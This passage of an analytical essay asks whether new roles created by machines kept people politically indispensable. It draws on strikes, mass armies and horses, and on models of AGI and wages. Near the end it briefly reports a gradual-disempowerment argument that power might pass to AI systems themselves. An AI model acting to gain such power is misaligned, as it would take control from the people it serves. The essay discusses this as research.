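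In August 1980, the management of the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk agreed to a pay rise for its own workers, and Lech Wałęsa, the strike's leader, declared the strike over. Workers from smaller enterprises protested that the authorities would crush them if the shipyard went back alone. Some of the shipyard workers stayed, and the strike continued on behalf of everyone. Two weeks later the Polish government accepted the right of workers throughout the country to form independent trade unions. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned the new union, Solidarity, the following year.

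Private settlements are also less likely when a group demands something that employers or governments cannot grant to it alone. By late October 1978, Iran's oil workers were calling for the release of all political prisoners and an end to martial law. In December they demanded the shah's departure, which he could not grant to the oil workers alone.

The strikers were much less successful at deciding what came afterwards. At the end of December the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, set up a committee to supervise the strikes and restore production for domestic use. The workers had committees at each site, but no strong national organisation that could negotiate with him as an equal. Jafari describes how Khomeini's committee bypassed the left-wing strikers and, by late January, oversaw almost the whole industry, including permits for exports.

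The new government needed oil as much as the shah had. Workers' councils that supported a form of self-management clashed with the new managers between 1979 and 1981, and the authorities suppressed and dissolved the councils.

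## Whether new dependencies were the main reason

Being needed did not protect Iran's oil workers for long. But the last premise of the argument from new dependency is only that new dependencies were the main reason the forecasts of dispensability failed. "Main reason" could mean that they were necessary for that failure, sufficient for it, or the largest of several causes.

If new dependencies were necessary to keep people politically indispensable, the forecasts would have come true without them. Evidence for this claim would come from places where machines took people's work without creating other roles, and those people then became politically dispensable. Any group that kept its influence without a new role would be evidence against the claim as a general rule.

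If new dependencies were sufficient to keep people from becoming dispensable, operators and technicians would have won concessions even without unions, votes or a shortage of labour. Workers who were needed to keep a machine running, but whom employers could still ignore, would be counterexamples.

Most people who call something the main reason probably mean that it contributed more than any other cause. This is the hardest claim to test because it requires measuring very different causes on one scale, which sometimes doesn't exist. If a strike needed both a union and hard-to-replace strikers to succeed, neither cause explains more of the success than the other.

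### Did the forecasts fail?

Some of the forecasts came partly true. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and Germany in 2011. France now has the professional army de Gaulle wanted, although it took more than sixty years and France gave up its conscripts in the process. The labour share in the United States has fallen since the early 2000s. Stoppages involving at least 1,000 American workers also fell, from nearly 300 a year in the 1970s to about 15 a year in the 2010s. The falling labour share makes it hard to believe that workers strike less because employers concede more readily.

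According to The American Interest, automation began to seriously hurt American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when the public had largely stopped discussing it. Wages then grew fastest for the highest and lowest earners and more slowly for those in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate. Some forecasters of the 1960s may have been wrong only about the timing.

Mass unemployment did not arrive when forecasters predicted, governments still needed very large armies until at least 1945, and ordinary people in the rich democracies kept the vote after their governments stopped conscripting them. New dependencies would have to explain why these forecasts failed.

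### Machines that nobody bought

The forecasts may instead have failed because the machines were never built or did not work as promised. In 1961 General Motors installed the first Unimate, a programmable mechanical arm, at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey, where it handled red-hot door handles. Workers were glad to be rid of the task. But labour was plentiful, and The American Interest reports that manufacturers were reluctant to buy an expensive, unproven machine. General Motors did not build its first automated spot-welding line, with 28 robots, until 1970, according to Assembly Magazine. Tedium (2018) quotes Ford's director of manufacturing as saying of robots in 1980, "We've moved slowly in this area". The Computer History Museum notes that few of the American companies that entered the robot business in the 1970s survived.

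Price was one obstacle to adopting robots. Kawasaki Robotics says its first robot, a Unimate built under licence in 1969, cost 12 million yen, about 33 years of pay for a new graduate earning 30,000 yen a month at the time. Industries with severe labour shortages were still interested. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that robots had spread faster in Japan and Germany than in the United States because workers there were scarcer and more expensive.

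Computers were also rare, with only about 16,000 in the United States in the mid-1960s. When the 1966 commission on automation surveyed the country's 36 largest industries, it expected no automation in sixteen of them over the next decade. Todd Gitlin, a leader of the radical student group Students for a Democratic Society, had hoped to organise workers whom machines had displaced, but admitted that his movement had failed to make a case for the size of the effect. Most of the machines that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution feared were not in use, which is a good explanation of why it was wrong about the years after 1964.

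Slow adoption explains why people kept their jobs better than it explains why they kept any leverage. An American manufacturer could do without robots because it could easily hire people, which also made it easy to replace workers who went on strike.

The historian Jason Resnikoff (2022), in *Labor's End*, goes further and treats automation as an ideology. He argues that employers talked about abolishing manual labour while using new machines to make people work harder. His best example is the office computer, which he discusses in *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder* (Zocalo Public Square). Managers worried that payrolls were growing and that clerks might unionise, so they bought computers hoping to need fewer clerks. But somebody had to type the data onto punched cards, and one manager complained in the late 1950s that he had as many clerks and keypunch operators as before.

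American clerical employment doubled from 4.5 million to 9 million between 1947 and 1956. Computers cannot have caused much of that increase, because hardly any offices had one until the mid-1950s. The continued growth in the number of clerks until the 1980s, when computers were common, is more relevant, but we do not know how many clerks the same amount of paperwork would have required without computers.

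Resnikoff's general claim is too strong. In *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, a review of the book in Catalyst, the urban planning scholar Chris Tilly calculated that inflation-adjusted output per American manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974 and more than doubled again by 1997. Some of this came from making employees work faster and from producing more microchips and fewer clothes, but he attributes most of it to better technology. He argues that employment held up in some cases because new systems often break down at first and because cheaper products sell in larger quantities.

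Robots were also only one kind of automation. Before Kawasaki sold its first Unimate, Japanese manufacturers had automated production lines with single-purpose machines. Over two centuries, employers bought many machines that worked, including power looms and automatic telephone switches. A lack of adoption can explain why a forecast about the 1960s failed, but it can't explain why people still had leverage after employers installed the machines.

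### Work that machines had not touched

Another possibility is that people who lost factory jobs, or never got one, found work that machines could not yet do. American factories employed about 19.5 million people in 1979 and fewer than 13 million in 2019, while total employment outside farming grew from about 90 million to about 150 million. Much of the growth was in hospitals, schools, restaurants and care homes. Tilly observes that Americans still do a lot of manual labour, but that less of it is "metal-banging" and more is serving customers or looking after people.

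Most of this work is not a new dependency. A hospital needs nurses to turn patients over in bed whether or not a car factory has bought robots.

Service work gave some people leverage and others very little. A nurses' strike can close wards within hours, although patients suffer before the hospital's owners do. A restaurant can usually replace a waiter within a week. Demand for services therefore explains well why jobs survived, but it explains why workers kept leverage only in some occupations.

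Government policy may have helped too. The 1966 commission thought the real cause of unemployment was that the government had done too little to keep the economy growing. President Johnson had signed a large tax cut in February 1964, and unemployment fell from over 5 per cent at the start of that year to 4 per cent at the end of 1965. With more spending on the Vietnam War, the rate eventually fell to 3.4 per cent.

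This is reasonable evidence that policy could keep people in work, but it does little to show that warnings about automation led to the policy. Johnson signed the tax cut almost a month before the committee sent him its memorandum, and the economists who designed the cut mostly blamed unemployment on weak spending rather than machines. Warnings about automation did influence the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962. About a million people took part in its training programmes, but the programmes do not seem to have reduced unemployment much. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, responded more directly by pressing employers to guarantee workers' annual wages, which would have reduced the savings from replacing them. He won a limited version from Ford in 1955.

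### Railways and rival armies

The railway greatly increased the number of soldiers a government could use. Before railways, an army mostly ate what it could find on the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies had to keep moving partly to avoid starving, and an army of millions would have starved almost at once.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made it possible to supply armies of millions, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less desirable. The averages below come from their 2012 working paper of the same name and cover only years in which a great power was at war.

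| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they took about the same share of the population. To find out when this changed, the researchers compared each country's forces before and after three dates, using 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war. They found no significant change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, forces were on average about 2 million larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available, forces were about 1.2 million smaller, and the share was 2 percentage points lower.

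Many other things changed around those dates, so the researchers also measured the length of railway track. Each additional 1,000 kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. When they accounted for track length, most of the difference between the years before and after 1859 disappeared, as we would expect if railways caused it.

The researchers cite evidence that governments expecting a war tended to nationalise railways instead of building longer ones, which makes it less likely that governments built railways because they already wanted large armies. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, since trains could do little to increase the number of sailors. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by more than 1,200 per cent.

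The evidence about missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the relationship between missiles and smaller armies disappears if the calculation leaves out both world wars. Armies may have shrunk largely because no great power had to fight another.

Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, give more weight to the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, which they think changed the nature of warfare. The two views are compatible if those wars mostly changed how armies fought. In 1794 the French army was about twice as large as at its previous peak in 1747, but in 1918 it was 6.6 times as large as in 1812.

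Railways made a mass army possible, but a government also needed a reason to raise one. When the researchers accounted for the forces of neighbouring great powers, they found that countries mobilised more people if their neighbours did, and the estimated effect of railways became somewhat smaller. They point out that the neighbours also had railways, so some of the apparent effect of rivalry may be an effect of technology. The effects of railways and rivalry probably depended on each other, since a government that could feed two million soldiers would have had little reason to call them up without a dangerous neighbour.

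This seriously weakens the claim that governments went on needing ordinary people mainly because of new dependencies. Railways did create a need for drivers, signalmen and track workers, but most of the extra people in these armies were soldiers, and many were riflemen, doing a job that had existed for centuries. HistoryNet suggests that farm and workshop machines even made recruits available, because they reduced the need for muscle power and left young men with worse prospects at home. Competition between governments made these men useful again, and would have done so even if no machine had ever needed repair.

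Some evidence suggests that governments gave soldiers something in return. Universal conscription, which took middle-class men as well as the poor, was more common where railways were longer, and democracies had a larger share of their people in the military than other great powers did. A few countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. These patterns fit the premise that rulers bargain with people they need, although democracies may simply have found it easier to persuade people to fight.

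### Cheap weapons and established rights

Orwell's forecast failed largely because cheap weapons could still be effective. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and recognised Algeria's independence two years later, after a long war against nationalists armed mainly with rifles, mines and home-made bombs. In Vietnam, soldiers hung up containers of urine to mislead American sensors that detected people by smell. Four decades later, cheap roadside bombs caused about half of American combat deaths in Iraq. New dependencies explain little of this, because the rebels put pressure on their opponents by fighting rather than by withholding their labour. But cheap weapons work best against foreign forces that can withdraw. The Soviet Union was willing to stay in Hungary in November 1956, and its tanks crushed most of the armed resistance in about a week.

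Political rights can also last after the people who hold them have stopped being useful. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, after campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

Pensioners are a larger example. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged the better-off ones extra to pay for it. Many were furious and threatened to withhold their votes, which led Congress to repeal most of the law the following year. But pensioners have advantages that other unneeded people might lack. Most of them have worked, their children care what happens to them, and nearly everybody else hopes to become a pensioner. We therefore can't infer from their success how voters would treat a large group of younger people whom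 nobody had ever needed.

Rights can also be taken away from people whose work is still needed. Between 1890 and 1908, the southern American states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to take the vote from most Black men. Landowners still depended heavily on Black workers to grow cotton, but they could keep the labour without conceding the vote.

### Workers who were needed and workers who had leverage

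French railwaymen had the kind of job that the argument from new dependency describes. Trains had replaced coaches and wagons, and by 1910 neither the economy nor the army could do without the people who ran the railways. When railwaymen went on strike that October, Prime Minister Aristide Briand called them up for military service and ordered them to run the trains as soldiers. Anyone who refused could face a military court. The strike collapsed within about a week.

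Seven years later, after a disastrous offensive, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack again. Most were infantrymen, whose role was far older than the railway. General Philippe Pétain, the new commander, had some of the leaders shot, but he also suspended large offensives, improved the food and gave the men more regular leave. These men were already soldiers, so the government could not threaten to conscript them. They were also armed and numerous, and the government needed them to defend Paris against the German army.

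Keypunch operators, who fed data to computers, were a new dependency because the machines were useless without them. Yet Mary Roberge, a clerical worker at a Massachusetts insurance company that used punched cards, earned $47.50 a week in 1959. Her employer strictly limited visits to the toilet and allowed no coffee breaks. An employer afraid of losing such workers would probably have allowed the breaks, though low pay does not prove that the workers had no leverage.

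New York's refuse collectors did a much older job. When they struck in February 1968, about 100,000 tons of rubbish piled up in nine days. Mayor John Lindsay wanted the governor, Nelson Rockefeller, to send in the National Guard. Rockefeller refused and backed a better pay offer than the mayor's.

The two American groups differed mainly in organisation. Most office workers had no union, whereas the refuse collectors had one that could call nearly all of them out on strike together. Birmingham's computer staff, who had a union, were able to delay doctors' pay rises. Their new role let them do damage, but they still had to organise before anyone would bargain with them.

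These four cases show that new roles and leverage do not always go together, but they are too few to show how often new roles gave people leverage.

### Which meaning survives?

New dependencies were not sufficient. Machines depended on the French railwaymen and American keypunch operators, but the people in charge could still ignore or coerce these workers.

New dependencies were not always necessary, either. New York's refuse collectors, French infantrymen and American pensioners all won concessions without them. In the 1960s, most Americans would have stayed employed even if the new machines had never needed operators or repairmen, because few of the machines had arrived and customers wanted more of the work people could already do.

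The claim is more plausible over two centuries. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2 per cent are. If no other work had appeared, most of the farm workers' descendants would have had no labour to withhold. But any other work would have given them some, whether mending tractors or teaching children, and only some of that work exists because a machine replaced people.

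The best evidence that new dependencies contributed more than any rival explanation is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that new tasks almost exactly offset displacement in the United States between 1947 and 1987. But not all of those tasks came from automation, and demand for labour does not necessarily give workers political leverage. Other explanations usually fit the remaining forecasts better. Railways and hostile neighbours explain more about the armies of 1914, cheap weapons explain more about Algeria, and established rights explain why American 18-year-olds can still vote. New dependencies might have been the main reason in the case of industrial workers in some periods, but nobody has shown that they were for the forecasts as a whole.

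New dependencies were more plausibly necessary in particular trades. Lancashire's mule minders would have had nothing to bargain with if the self-acting mule had not needed people to mend its threads and supervise the piecers. But they also needed their union. Without it, they might have ended up like the labourers who worked Nasmyth's planing machines.

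## Whether AI could fill the new roles as well

The labourers who worked Nasmyth's planing machines had jobs because no machine could yet load and watch a planer. Someone would have had to design another machine to replace them. Employers usually waited years or decades for such a machine and needed people in the meantime. General-purpose AI could greatly shorten the wait, since a system that takes over an old task might also learn the new one.

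### Training people and training machines

Suppose a new kind of plant needs technicians who take two years to train. If no machine can do their job until twenty years from now, the technicians can bargain for most of a career. If AI can do the job within six months, the owner never has to train anyone. If AI can do it after three years, technicians get the jobs but have bargaining power for only about a year.

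New roles will stop protecting people only if AI takes up new tasks before people can learn them, or does them more cheaply soon afterwards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to expect this. The owner of an AI system can retrain it quickly and copy it for the cost of the computing, whereas every human expert needs years of training. Each mule minder in Lancashire, for example, had to learn the job separately. But a task that nobody has done before has no records for AI to learn from, so employers may need people to do it first and teach the AI.

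AI would also have to do physical work to fill all the new roles. If an AI did all the flying and analysis for a Predator patrol, the air force would still depend just as much on its mechanics.

Workers in the new roles could lose their leverage even if AI could not do everything they do, just as Reagan's government could refuse the air traffic controllers' demands without restoring every flight. Whether AI can do jobs that anyone could learn in a week matters little, because the people in those jobs have little leverage to lose.

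### What happened to the horse

Horses kept their place in the economy through a century of new machines, and then lost it.

A horse could pull about 50 times as much weight on a canal as on a road. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, some observers expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but cheaper transport increased traffic so much that overall demand for horses at least held steady. Railways seemed a greater threat to that demand. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833.

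But trains could only go where there were tracks, and somebody had to get goods and passengers to the station. The historian F. M. L. Thompson wrote that without carts and carriages, the railways would have been like "stranded whales". In April 1839 the coach owner George Sherman said that the new omnibuses and cabs would employ at least as many horses as the coaches had, according to *Horse drawn society* (2008). He was right, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s for a horse in 1872, 23 per cent more than it had paid for the same type five years earlier.

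The Victorian Web reports that London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, and that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910. The railway replaced horses on long routes but created a need for them on short ones. Many of the horses in the station yards were therefore newly needed, as the loom mechanics had been. Anyone forecasting in 1900 that the working horse would disappear would have had to explain why so many earlier forecasts had failed.

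Motor vehicles could do the short journeys too. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The United States had about three million horses by 1960. Counts of the earlier US population differ, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* gives just over 21 million horses and mules for 1900, but the number fell by 85 to 90 per cent whichever count is used.

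Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that tractors replaced horses slowly, and that the two coexisted on American farms for several decades. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940, most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no draft animals. A visitor could easily have concluded that tractors would never replace the horse.

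Falling demand also made horses cheaper to keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which probably delayed the replacement of some horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. A reader commenting on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* observed that towns also rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. The reader suggested that people who mostly talk to colleagues at work might similarly become less productive once most of those colleagues are AI systems.

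The history of the horse shows that a long run of new roles can end when a machine arrives that can do both the old work and the new, but it doesn't show whether AI is such a machine or is more like the railway. Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* makes a similar point about forecasts in general. In 1798 Malthus predicted that population growth would always cancel out any gain in living standards, which fit almost all of history up to then but not what followed. The article argues that as machines get smarter, they would need fewer and fewer people to maintain and program them, and eventually none, provided they become roughly as intelligent as people fairly soon.

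### How people differ from horses

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between workers and horses famous. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used it partly to warn against a common statistic, output per worker. The harvest per horse rises as tractors replace horses, so the remaining horses seem to become more productive. The number of telephone calls per operator rises in the same way as a company dismisses its operators, and becomes infinite when none are left. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that an industry needs its workers.

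In a later passage transcribed by Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. In his day, that still left a good deal of work for people. Bainbridge's plant operators, for example, were there to handle faults that nobody had written instructions for. Current AI systems can learn many tasks from examples, without written rules, so a lack of instructions now protects fewer jobs.

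In 2015 the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee objected that Leontief had missed several important differences between people and horses, but he had already recognized some of them. In 1979 he wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and added that in a democracy they could vote. He wanted them to vote for a shorter working week and for policies that would keep up the incomes of people who worked less.

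People can own property, so they could live on profits if wages disappeared, and owners have political leverage because they can withhold their capital. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of a society's wealth. The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), asked what would happen to people without property if their work stopped being worth the cost of keeping them. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil revenue, and the 2014 dividend was $1,884. Alaskans voted two to one for the fund that pays it, which shows that voters can win such income for themselves, but residents who are angry with the government cannot stop oil production by refusing the dividend.

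People also choose what to buy. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies have to care what customers want. But most customers get their money from work. If wages shrank as a share of income and nothing replaced them, companies would have less to lose when customers shopped elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the strongest protection for jobs was that people like to deal with other people. Regulars go to a bar partly for the company, and a coach can motivate someone in a way that an exercise book cannot. This preference could keep many people employed, but bartenders have less political leverage than power station workers because a government can survive a strike by them for longer.

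Finally, people can protect themselves by voting or revolting. The vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as it does pensioners, though Black southerners lost the vote while landowners still depended on their work. A revolt succeeds largely when soldiers and police refuse to suppress it, so the threat of revolt would protect people less if machines did more of the work of soldiers and police.

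### An economy in which AI can do every task

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 model defined new tasks as ones in which people had the advantage, so new tasks helped workers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) removed that advantage and asked what would happen to work and wages if computers could do everything, including tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that we learn how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing resources, or compute. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit, although it is finite at any moment.

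The first premise covers physical work, which Restrepo assumes computers could do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human one. He also assumes that enough extra compute can make up for anything a machine lacks compared with a person.

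For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α (alpha) is the compute needed to match one person. If α is 200, then three people and 1,000 units of compute do as much as eight people. If α is infinite, only people can do the work, which is what the first premise rules out in the long run.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, national security and policing. Supplementary work doesn't have to expand or rise excessively in price for the economy to keep growing. He suggests that hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

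Over time AI takes on all the bottleneck work. If people kept the job of repairing power lines while AI did everything else, the economy would produce more and more of everything except repairs as compute grew. Each additional repair would become more valuable, until it was worth using compute to make repairs even if that took an enormous amount. People could still repair lines alongside the machines. Supplementary work might never become valuable enough to justify using compute on it, so people might have some of it to themselves.

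At that point output becomes a sum. If a line repairer does work that would otherwise take 200 units of compute, then by going to work she frees 200 units for something else. Her effect on the economy is the same as if someone had added 200 units to the country's data centres. Adding up everyone in the same way gives

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Y is output, A is the output from one unit of compute, and H is all human work measured by the compute it saves. Supplementary work that only people do adds a further amount, which has an upper limit. Before AGI, compute and labour multiplied each other's usefulness. Now each adds to output separately.

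The repairer's wage equals the value of the 200 units she saves. It stays above zero because compute is never free, but it does not rise with the economy. People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise AI would take over their jobs. The table uses invented figures, with A set at 1 and H at 100.

| Compute | Human work | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Output lost if half of all people stop work |
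|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages are the same in every row, while the labour share tends towards zero.

Restrepo also extends the model to science. If AI can do all the essential research, new knowledge grows with compute instead of with the number of scientists. In this version of the model, AI could even do the inventing that Leopold Bloom expected would create a job for another man.

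Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away the last row might be. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10²¹ operations a second, and puts a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and eight million times the capacity of those computers. If compute kept growing about a thousandfold every 16 years, as it did from 2007 to 2023, human brains would make up 1 per cent of the total after roughly 37 to 47 years. But AI does not have to imitate an accountant's whole brain to do accounts, so the brain may be a bad measure of the compute a job requires. Companies may also add compute much faster or more slowly than before.

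Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do all work, including new tasks, and shows what would follow. Restrepo does not try to show that this assumption will come true, so the model, like the 2019 one, cannot settle whether people or AI would do the new tasks.

### When half of all people stop work

Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

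Economists often treat output as proportional to labour raised to a power of about 0.6, which is close to labour's share of income. If half of all people stopped work, output would fall by 34 per cent, since 0.5^0.6 is about 0.66. The loss would probably be larger in the first few weeks, because the formula assumes that the remaining workers can move smoothly into the most useful jobs, and a bus driver cannot immediately run a power station. In the last row of the table, the same stoppage would reduce output by 0.5 per cent, which an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would make up in two months.

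The model also implies that workers who are not poor could still have little leverage over their employers. Suppose a technician earns £200 a day and the compute to do her job also costs £200. If she goes on strike, her employer can rent the compute with the wages he saves and loses nothing. A hotel receptionist might earn £150 a day for work that would cost £180 in compute, so she could demand up to £30 more a day before it became cheaper to replace her. However, employers would need spare compute, and its price would rise if millions of people stopped work on the same day.

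Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* that Restrepo thinks most human work isn't important enough to be worth automating, though Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility". It would offer little reassurance about political dispensability, because people would keep the jobs whose loss nobody would treat as a crisis. Restrepo's list of likely bottlenecks includes both keeping order and defending the country.

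People could have a great deal of leverage during the transition. If progress depends mainly on AI learning new skills, Restrepo expects sudden changes. Workers in an essential task that AI cannot yet do would earn a large premium, then lose it when AI learned the last task they were trained for. If progress is limited mainly by compute, pay would change more gradually. If the changes are sudden, the last essential workers might be able to demand almost anything for a few years. They could use that time to bargain for everybody, as Iran's oil workers did, or settle for a pay rise.

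### Comparative advantage and weak links

A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who called it "nonsensical" to imagine machines with a comparative advantage in every activity. They are right about that, because comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do a task. Even if AI is better at everything, its lead will be larger at some tasks than at others, and people will have a comparative advantage where its lead is smallest.

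The same was true of tractors. In the article's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or move a ton of goods five miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or move a ton 50 miles. A farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare transport. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can plough the other two and still move a ton ten miles further than if it had ploughed all three. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and using it increases output. But if the horse's feed costs more than the extra ten miles of transport earn, the farmer is better off without the horse.

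People need food and housing too, so their wages could in principle fall below what they need to live on. Restrepo thinks this is unlikely for workers as a group. He argues that they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before, so competition should keep their total wages at least that high. The argument is weaker if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land and energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both.

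In any case, comparative advantage can help a farmer decide which job to give a horse, but it doesn't measure how much he would lose if the horse refused.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti raise a more serious difficulty in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which describes the economy as a chain with weak links. If tasks cannot easily replace one another, the slowest-improving tasks hold back output, however good machines become at the rest. Suppose output is 2 / (1/M + 1/P), where M is machine work and P is human work. When both are 1, output is 1. If machine work then grows without limit while human work stays at 1, output rises only towards 2.

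In this economy, automation makes people more important. If half of them stopped work, output would fall by a third at the start, but by half once machine work is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti fitted a more detailed model to American history and found that automation would speed up growth only slowly. They estimated that output would be 4 per cent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

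Restrepo's bottlenecks are weak links, so his account of the economy has much in common with the weak-link account. But he assumes that AI can eventually do all of them, while in the weak-link account people keep doing some essential tasks for a long time. His result would fail if there were even one important task that AI could not do. Whether that task would protect most people depends on whether almost anyone could learn it or only a few specialists could.

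### Scarce materials, costly compute and human athletes

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, accept that Restrepo's reasoning describes a possible future but question several of his assumptions, including that only compute and labour limit output. Rare earth minerals could also be a bottleneck, since more compute does not produce more of them. Such a bottleneck might slow growth a great deal, but it would increase mine owners' leverage more than most workers'. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

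Another assumption is that compute keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but higher spending contributed more and cannot keep multiplying at that rate indefinitely.

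Even when a machine can do a job, using it may cost too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, such as inspecting goods. It found that hiring people would still make sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also argue that on some problems a lot of extra computing brings only a little improvement. Their example is a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI system had scored 16 per cent and the average person 62 per cent. Newer systems have since overtaken the average person. This doesn't refute the general argument, but it shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

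The high cost of AI protects workers' jobs better than it protects their bargaining power. An employer cannot credibly threaten to replace a worker with AI that would cost a hundred times as much. But if the AI would cost only 20 per cent more, the employer can use the threat to keep wages down without installing anything.

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. They add that this may not matter much for growth, because an economy could keep expanding without AI athletes as long as AI did enough of the other work. It may not matter much for political leverage either, since a strike by footballers would annoy millions of people but would not stop a government from paying its army.

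Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain as reliably as Restrepo suggests. He compares full automation with an economy without AI, but workers today might be worse off after moving from partial to full automation. His wage predictions also depend on competitive markets, in which people are paid what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become so rich and politically powerful that workers would no longer be paid this way.

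### What governments would do without needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how that loss of influence could happen without anyone planning it. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. If AI also ran much of the security apparatus, fewer soldiers would be there who might refuse to fire on a crowd. French infantrymen won better treatment in 1917 by refusing to attack, but commanders of an army of machines would have no such reason to compromise.

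They expect competition to push governments and companies to replace people with AI even if their leaders would rather keep people in charge, because those who insisted on human workers would fall behind. They also don't think redistribution would solve the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The paper relies mostly on reasoning and historical analogy, and it does not estimate how soon any of this might happen. It also describes the US labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, although that share has fallen since the early 2000s. But its main argument is close to the argument from new dependency without the second premise, that machines leave new roles for people.

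In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Some governments that depend on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people, and Drago and Laine think governments and companies that get their revenue from AI would have even less. They focus on the small group of people who control AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also consider that power might pass to the AI systems themselves. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and they want it to be widely available, so that people keep some economic power.

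Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overstate the same comparison in *Position* when they write that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia has spent heavily on public jobs and free health care while holding no national elections, which suggests that a government can look after people well without giving them a say. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil income does not automatically take power away from citizens who already have it.

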